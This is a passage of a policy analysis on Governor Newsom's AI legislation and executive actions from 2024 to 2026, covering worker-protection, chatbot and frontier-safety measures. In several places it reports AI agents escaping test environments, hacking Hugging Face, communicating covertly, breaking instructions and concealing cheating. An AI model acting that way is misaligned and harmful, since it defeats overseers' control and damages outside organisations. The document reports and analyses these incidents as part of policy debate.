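Newsom wrote that the No Robo Bosses Act imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, an analysis by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, gives scheduling software as an example of such a tool. Newsom had made a similar complaint a year earlier, that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". The complaint was fair, because using a program to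 plan shifts in a warehouse does not pose the same danger as letting it choose whom to fire.

His other reason, that California should first see how well the privacy agency's new rules worked, was weaker. Those rules gave workers some rights to notice, access and opting out, but he had tried to narrow them that spring. In April he told the agency to stay within its mandate, while legislators were considering their own AI bills. In October he vetoed one of those bills partly because the agency had acted.

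Industry groups had claimed that SB 7 could cost employers more than $1 billion. After the veto, CalChamber (2025) said it was grateful that the governor had "heard the concerns" of the bill's opponents.

The other bill, AB 1064, concerned companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship. Parents had sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. The first version of the bill, described in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), would have required developers to classify their systems by how much harm they could do to children, which was quite close to evaluating "actual risks". The Legislature removed this requirement and several other provisions. The bill that reached Newsom barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, such as encouraging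 self-harm, having sexual conversations or flattering a child at the expense of the truth.

In his message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), Newsom called such interactions "abhorrent" but said the bill might unintentionally ban minors from using these products at all. On 19 September, a coalition led by CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, had asked him to veto the bill. The Legislature's analysis quotes the coalition's argument that a general-purpose model could not comply without shutting out everyone under 18. For example, a chatbot might give ordinary advice about healthy eating to a teenager with an undisclosed eating disorder.

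The coalition and Newsom had a point, because a developer can make a chatbot less likely to flatter people but can hardly show that it never will. But "total ban" was probably an exaggeration. According to the same analysis, a chatbot counted as a companion only if it remembered the user, asked unprompted questions about emotions and kept up a conversation about personal matters, so a company could apparently have offered teenagers a version that lacked one of those features.

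Newsom had just signed a milder bill on the same danger. SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, to remind minors that they are talking to a machine and should take breaks, and to stop chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors. OpenAI praised the signing, according to Newsday, while Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger". The group's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto of AB 1064 on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

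In his veto message for AB 1064, unlike the one for SB 1047, Newsom promised to develop a particular kind of bill the next year, on young people's use of AI.

### The measures of 2026

Newsom started with the state's own purchases. On 30 March 2026, he ordered officials to plan new contracting standards that would require AI companies to explain their safeguards against illegal content, bias and civil rights violations. The Office of the Governor's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* presents the order as a response to weaker federal standards.

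The R Street Institute objects that the order would hold a tool that summarises meeting notes to the same standard as one used for predictive policing. It would be odd for Newsom to treat those two alike after his SB 1047 veto message. But he asked officials for a plan, and they could still set different standards for different uses.

On 10 September he signed SB 1119, keeping the promise he made when he vetoed AB 1064. According to the law firm WilmerHale's review of the session, published by Mondaq (2026), SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets an injured child or the child's parents sue. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* says a chatbot law he signed that month, apparently SB 1119, requires companies to assess risks before launch. He also signed AB 1709, which is mainly about social media and bans certain addictive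 features on online platforms for users under 16.

SB 1119 is stricter than SB 243 and burdens AI companies directly, so Newsom's objection to AB 1064 was not an excuse for doing nothing. But the companies' position had also changed. In January, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint ballot measure on children and AI, then put it on hold in February to negotiate with the Legislature. Newsom may have signed a law that OpenAI, the best-known chatbot company, could accept.

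Newsom signed SB 947, the new "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September. From July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person confirm the decision with other information, and must tell the employee. The Senate committee's analysis gives the example of a man named Diallo, who lost his job because a laid-off manager had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system locked him out, security staff escorted him from the building, and the company took three weeks to work out why.

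National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that the law is narrower than SB 7. It does not apply to all the decisions SB 7 covered, such as hiring and promotion, and it requires employers to notify workers only afterwards. These changes address Newsom's complaint about innocuous tools, but they also mean the law would not help someone rejected by interview-scoring software. California's civil rights rules already forbid discrimination through such tools, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The same article puts the civil penalty for breaking the new law at $500.

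The Chamber opposed SB 947 despite these changes. It also opposed SB 951, which requires employers to say when AI has caused a mass layoff, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Newsom signed both bills and said in his office's release, *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), that AI should not come "at the expense of workers and families". Other laws in the package restrict emotion-reading surveillance at work and protect doctors' freedom to overrule clinical software.

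WilmerHale counts three vetoes of AI and privacy bills in 2026. Newsom rejected SB 903, on AI in psychotherapy, partly because its definitions were imprecise and might have hindered therapists. He rejected AB 1542, which would have banned the sale of sensitive personal information even with the person's consent, because it would have taken that choice away from consumers and the state budget did not cover its costs. He had similar concerns about the breadth and feasibility of the third bill, AB 2575.

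### Risk, opposition or design?

The table sets out the main measures. "Unclear" means that the accounts above do not establish a position or a reason.

| Measure | Risk addressed | Industry position | Newsom's decision | His stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 AI bills, 2024 | Faked images, voices and election material in half of them; various in the rest | Unclear for the group | Signed | They deal with "specific, known risks" |
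| AB 2286, 2024 | Accidents with driverless lorries | TechNet and the Chamber opposed | Vetoed | The vehicle department had a framework |
| Privacy agency's rules, 2025 | Automated decisions and misuse of personal data | The Chamber wanted them narrowed | Asked for narrower rules | Cost and the agency's mandate |
| SB 243, 2025 | Self-harm and sexual content in chatbots | OpenAI praised the signing | Signed | Reports of dangerous conversations |
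| AB 1064, 2025 | Harm to children from companion chatbots | CCIA's coalition opposed | Vetoed | Might ban minors from using chatbots |
| SB 7, 2025 | Unfair automated decisions at work | The Chamber opposed | Vetoed | Too broad, and overlapped with the agency's rules |
| Procurement order, 2026 | Bias, illegal content and civil rights violations | Unclear | Issued | To prevent misuse and protect people's rights |
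| SB 1119, 2026 | Harm to children from companion chatbots | Unclear | Signed | Unclear, but he had promised such a bill |
| AB 1709, 2026 | Addictive online features | Unclear | Signed | Unclear |
| SB 947, 2026 | Automated discipline and dismissal | The Chamber opposed | Signed | To protect workers |
| SB 951, 2026 | Job losses caused by AI | The Chamber opposed | Signed | To protect workers |
| SB 903, 2026 | AI in psychotherapy | Unclear | Vetoed | Imprecise definitions |
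| AB 1542, 2026 | Sale of sensitive data | Unclear | Vetoed | Cost and loss of consumer choice |

The seriousness of the risk does not explain Newsom's decisions, because he has both signed and vetoed bills addressing the same risks. In October 2025 he signed one bill to protect children from chatbots and vetoed another. He also vetoed a bill on automated dismissals in 2025, then signed another bill on the subject in 2026.

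Industry opposition explains more, at least in 2024 and 2025. For every bill from those years where the table shows that business groups objected, Newsom sided with them. In 2026 he signed two bills that the Chamber opposed. Both mainly bind employers rather than AI developers, so a governor who cared most about protecting AI companies could have signed them. But SB 7 also mainly bound employers, and he vetoed it.

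The design of the bills fits his decisions best. Newsom vetoed broad bills on chatbots and dismissals and signed narrower ones on the same subjects. His objection to the broad bills was usually the one he had made to SB 1047, that it regulated even "basic functions". But companies also dislike broad bills most, so his preference for narrow bills and their lobbying usually predict the same veto. SB 947 helps somewhat to distinguish these explanations, because he signed the narrow version even though the Chamber opposed it. Still, employers may have cared less about stopping a bill with a $500 penalty than one they thought would cost them a billion dollars.

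His circumstances had also changed. By September 2026 he was in his last months as governor, had not ruled out running for president, and was using AI to contrast himself with Donald Trump. A law against being fired by a machine is easy to explain to voters and popular with unions, so we would expect him to sign it whether he was acting on ambition or on his policy views.

I think the record supports a modest version of the policy reading. Newsom was willing to regulate particular uses of AI if the rules were narrow, and by 2026 he would do so over the Chamber's objections. His letter to the privacy agency counts against a stronger version. When officials proposed broad rules on critical decisions and sensitive data, he asked for narrower ones, in language businesses were already using.

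The sample is small, and the decisions in it are not independent. He vetoed SB 7 and AB 1064 on the same day, and he signed SB 947 and SB 951 together, after the same union federation had sponsored both. The Legislature also decided which bills reached him. It never sent him AB 2930, and it softened others before passing them. The March 2026 version of SB 947, for example, would have required a human investigation whenever an employer used software "to assist" in a dismissal, but the final law requires human confirmation only when the employer relies "primarily" on the software. If legislators made such changes because they expected a veto, his signatures make him look more willing to regulate than he was.

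## Why did he propose in 2026 measures he had vetoed in 2024?

In November 2026, Newsom released a plan to require independent testing of AI models and to shut down dangerous ones in an emergency. SB 1047 had contained milder versions of both ideas. He had changed his mind quickly. In May, in an executive order on AI and jobs (Office of the Governor of California, 2026), he still cited the laws he had already signed as proof that economic growth was "fully compatible with common sense guardrails".

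### The attack on Hugging Face and the September order

KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* reports that California sued OpenAI over a July 2026 attack. According to the lawsuit, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running code. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recounts that these agents communicated secretly on message boards, broke their instructions and covered up cheating. Anthropic's agents also broke out of tests and attacked other organisations.

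On 9 September Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, lets the Government Operations Agency set up a system of "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models for safety. These organizations must have relevant expertise and no ties to the companies they assess. The scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires a company to use an auditor.

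A week later Newsom told Politico that he wanted to do more before leaving office, perhaps through a special session of the Legislature. "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this," he said in the interview, which California Political Review republished as *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026). He had been talking to legislative leaders, safety advocates and AI company representatives. He also blamed "the tendency of the Trump administration to do absolutely nothing".

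On 18 September he signed an executive order giving two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked them how the state could:

- require outside safety evaluators at AI companies;
- require independent verification of the safety frameworks that companies already publish;
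- require a kill switch;
- make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

The order did not itself require a shutoff, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out.

Newsom signed a voluntary scheme for outside evaluation and, nine days later, asked how to make evaluation compulsory. He could only sign or veto the bills the Legislature had sent him, so this was less of a reversal than it appears.

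### What the November report recommended

Newsom unveiled the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The experts were Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich of Stanford; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. None of them had led the group Newsom appointed after the veto.

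The table compares the main recommendations with the two earlier measures. It is based on accounts in CalMatters and Random Length News, which appears to have reprinted the governor's announcement.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write their own protocols | Developers write their own frameworks | The state sets a baseline |
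| Outside checks | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires | None required | Mandatory testing by state-licensed organisations |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | No requirement | Developers must show they can, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Report within 48 hours, with more kinds of incident included |
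| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on serious risks | Contractors and former employees as well |
| Using AI to build AI | No specific rule | No specific rule | Developers disclose the computing they use for it, and the state can impose a cap |

On most of these points the agency went further than the bill Newsom had vetoed. SB 1047 left shutdown decisions to developers unless the attorney general persuaded a court to step in. Under the new proposal, officials could order a shutdown themselves if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger had passed.

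The agency also suggested ways to keep auditors from getting too close to the companies they audit. Rif Saurous, who works for the testing non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies. The agency suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, and that it be able to revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence. Auditors would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. A surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors would fund CalCompute, which had until then depended on the state budget.

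The biggest addition concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The agency wanted the state to have the power to cap the use of AI in AI research if that use created a material risk of catastrophe. But it wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," in a passage quoted by AI Special Session, a campaign group that wants the cap to start now.

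The recommendations CalMatters lists include no new liability for developers, but Newsom addressed liability separately. On 1 December, he said he supported updating the law to hold AI companies responsible for harm and that he "had more liability running a wine store", according to Common Dreams' *'Newsom 2028 Is Now Open for Business!'*.

### Which developers would it cover?

Accounts of the report differ on which companies the new standards would cover. The governor's announcement says "all AI companies must follow" them. UA.News describes them as applying to major developers of advanced models, and CalMatters writes that developers of "large AI systems" would have to demonstrate a shutdown capability. None of the three gives a threshold for computing power, cost or revenue.

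If legislators simply added the new duties to SB 53, that law's compute and revenue thresholds would probably apply. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill from July, had already combined the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations with independent verification organisations.

Newsom's veto message criticized how SB 1047 chose which models to regulate, not its audits, shutdown duty or reporting deadlines. He could therefore propose all of these in 2026 without contradicting the message. He would contradict it if he wanted them to apply only to the largest models, and he has not explained why size would now be an acceptable test.

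Two of the new powers, to order a shutdown and to cap AI research, are quite close to what he asked for in 2024. Officials could use them only in response to a particular danger, which is a way of judging "actual risks". But the agency looked only at catastrophic risk, not at discrimination, job losses or harm to children. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored how people used AI. The same complaint would apply here, except that by November he had signed separate laws on children and workers.

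### Thirty days to pass a law

On 23 November, Newsom told the Sacramento Press Club that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He was confident that his successor, Xavier Becerra, would get it done, but thought that would take five or six months longer. He said he was ready to call a special session, but added, "I need to have partners." California Political Review took this to mean the leaders of the two legislative houses, who did not seem keen.

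Newsom had little influence left with legislators. Miller (2026), in *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped*, reported that his habitual last-minute demands on the Legislature had failed at the end of the 2026 session. He also had little time. Bills from the old session had all died on 30 November. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli said the new Legislature would meet for about two hours on 7 December to organise itself, then go home until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office.

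By 1 December it looked more likely that Becerra would decide whether to call a special session, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Newsom instead promised an executive order for the following week that would let agencies begin the administrative work for AI laws he expected to pass within a few months. He said four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. Josh Becker had proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and McNerney had proposed one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and said he wanted "real shutdown authority" in law.

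Newsom will therefore probably leave office without having to sign or veto any of these bills. That makes his proposals weaker evidence of what he wants than a signature would be, since he will not have to face the companies' objections to a final text.

### Did new evidence change his mind?

Newsom said the attack on Hugging Face prompted him to act. In 2024 the danger that AI systems would escape human control was mostly a forecast, and he had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it lacked an empirical analysis. By the summer of 2026, agents had attacked a company, which a governor who sincerely wanted evidence should have taken seriously.

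The attack also exposed a gap in SB 53, the law he had signed, which defines an incident so narrowly that a company might not have had to report a hack like this one to the state. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, though it might not have prevented the attack, because its restrictions on releasing and using models did not apply to a developer's own evaluations. But if it had covered the models involved, OpenAI would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the models down.

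People disagree about how much the attack proved. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, believes it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. His lectures on the subject appear in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. The sceptics writing in Breakthrough Journal saw little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition, but added that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Newsom could want outside testing without settling this dispute, because a company that cannot keep its software inside a test has a problem either way.

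New evidence explains the proposals on shutdown and incident reporting well, but it explains less well why he waited until September 2026 to ask for mandatory testing. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* reports that in June 2025 his own experts told him that capabilities had "rapidly advanced" since the veto and that models had been caught lying strategically, and warned that the cost of inaction could be "extremely high". Yet three months later he signed SB 53, which did not require independent audits.

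The attack also fell within the period in which Anthropic, in August 2024, had warned Newsom to expect serious misuse of AI, though it was a failure of testing and not misuse by a customer. The Legislature was in session for several weeks after the attack, so if the attack had convinced Newsom that California needed compulsory testing, he could have asked for a bill before the end of August, but there is no sign that he did.

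### Did he wait for the companies?

Most of the industry was still resisting in 2025. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Tech companies also threatened to leave the state over restrictive AI bills that year, and activists thought the threats had worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws* (2025).

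The two best-known AI companies changed their positions in September 2026. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and third-party monitoring, and both companies said they would accept outside evaluators. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI wrote that frontier safety would require action at "multiple levels of government". In 2024 it had argued that the federal government should handle these questions.

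Six days after Amodei's call, Newsom asked his agencies how to require outside evaluators. The companies moved first, as the pressure and industry readings predict. This sequence also explains why compulsory testing became acceptable in mid-September rather than in June 2025 or August 2026, which the new evidence does not explain.

But Newsom's agencies then proposed more than the companies had publicly offered. Agreeing to independent evaluation is a much smaller concession than letting state officials choose the evaluators or shut down a model. Anthropic said it was "encouraged" by the report, but its statement, as CalMatters describes it, mentions independent evaluation and not the shutdown power. The statement came from Tino (Mariano-Florentino) Cuéllar, the company's chief global affairs officer, who had helped lead Newsom's first group of experts.

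Some of the support for limiting AI research came from employees of frontier AI companies. In July, over 1,300 of them asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international agreements, according to the Institute for Progress. They believed their employers were close to fully automating that research. Their letter may have made the idea respectable, but it didn't mean that executives had given permission.

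Newsom also had less reason to fear the industry's money. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Newsom's longtime supporter Ron Conway. In October it reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while funds that support AI safety were gaining (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). That news came too late to influence the September order, but it could have made Newsom bolder in November.

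### Did the politics change?

*AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (Walters, 2026) cites an NBC poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote in the 2026 midterm elections. Democrats spent more than $100 million on advertisements accusing Republicans of being too accommodating to AI companies, and voters flipped control of Congress. Walters, a veteran California columnist, sees the backlash against AI reflected in Newsom's "shifting posture".

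Newsom had not announced that he was running for president in 2028, but few people doubted that he wanted to. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) grouped his September order with other Democratic contenders' efforts to respond to public alarm. In Washington, Newsom presented a report about California law and accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". He also issued an order with no obvious safety benefit, telling state agencies on 30 September to keep saying "artificial intelligence" instead of Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (CBS News).

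Newsom probably changed his position because voters cared more about AI safety by 2026. Public support alone does not explain the change, since SB 1047 had also polled well when he vetoed it. A politician can safely ignore the many voters who tell a pollster that they support an AI safety bill and then never think about it again. He cannot do that so easily when more than half of voters say the subject affected their vote.

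Trump's position gave Newsom a consistent argument for stricter state rules, one his veto message had anticipated, because Congress had still not acted by September 2026. But the federal government had been just as inactive when he signed SB 53 and when he issued his order in May, so federal inaction alone cannot explain the timing.

Newsom had not turned against the industry, and the political explanation does not require that he had. On 1 December he said he would welcome back technology executives who stopped supporting Trump, because he was "for addition, not subtraction", and that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman deserved "a seat at the table" when governments write AI rules. The Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants strong regulation, replied that his campaign would not get very far with that strategy. At the press club he had praised Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as an "extraordinary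 talent" whose company had raised state revenue.

If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 to protect California's AI companies and the taxes they bring in, his 2026 proposal is hard to explain, because he had at least as much reason to protect them then. The Legislature's budget analyst, Gabe Petek, warned in November that the state would face "severe budget shortfalls" if the AI boom proved to be a bubble and burst. Newsom may have decided that companies asking for rules would not leave because of them. He may also have worried less about losing revenue because someone else would be writing the next budget.

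The three explanations are hard to separate by timing, because the attack affected all of them. It gave Newsom new evidence, but it also alarmed the public and made it harder for the companies to claim that they could police themselves, so even a governor who cared only about donors or votes would have had reason to respond.

### What has he said about the veto?

Newsom does not appear to have said publicly whether vetoing SB 1047 was a mistake. At the press club on 23 November he was reluctant to name any regrets from his eight years in office. He came closest when he said "I want that five months back" about schools, which California had kept closed longer than some other states during the Covid-19 pandemic.

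Newsom could easily have said that he was right to wait and that the facts had since changed. He could also have said that he had always accepted the need for safety protocols and objected only to the bill's criteria for which models it covered. Voters would have learned more about the veto from either answer than from what he has told them since 2024.

When Newsom issued the September order, Wiener commended him and said he was glad that the framework he had laid out in 2024 "is still being used to guide policy in 2026". That is fair for audits, shutdown and incident reports, but Wiener's bill did not contain the cap on AI research. In November voters elected him to Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation.
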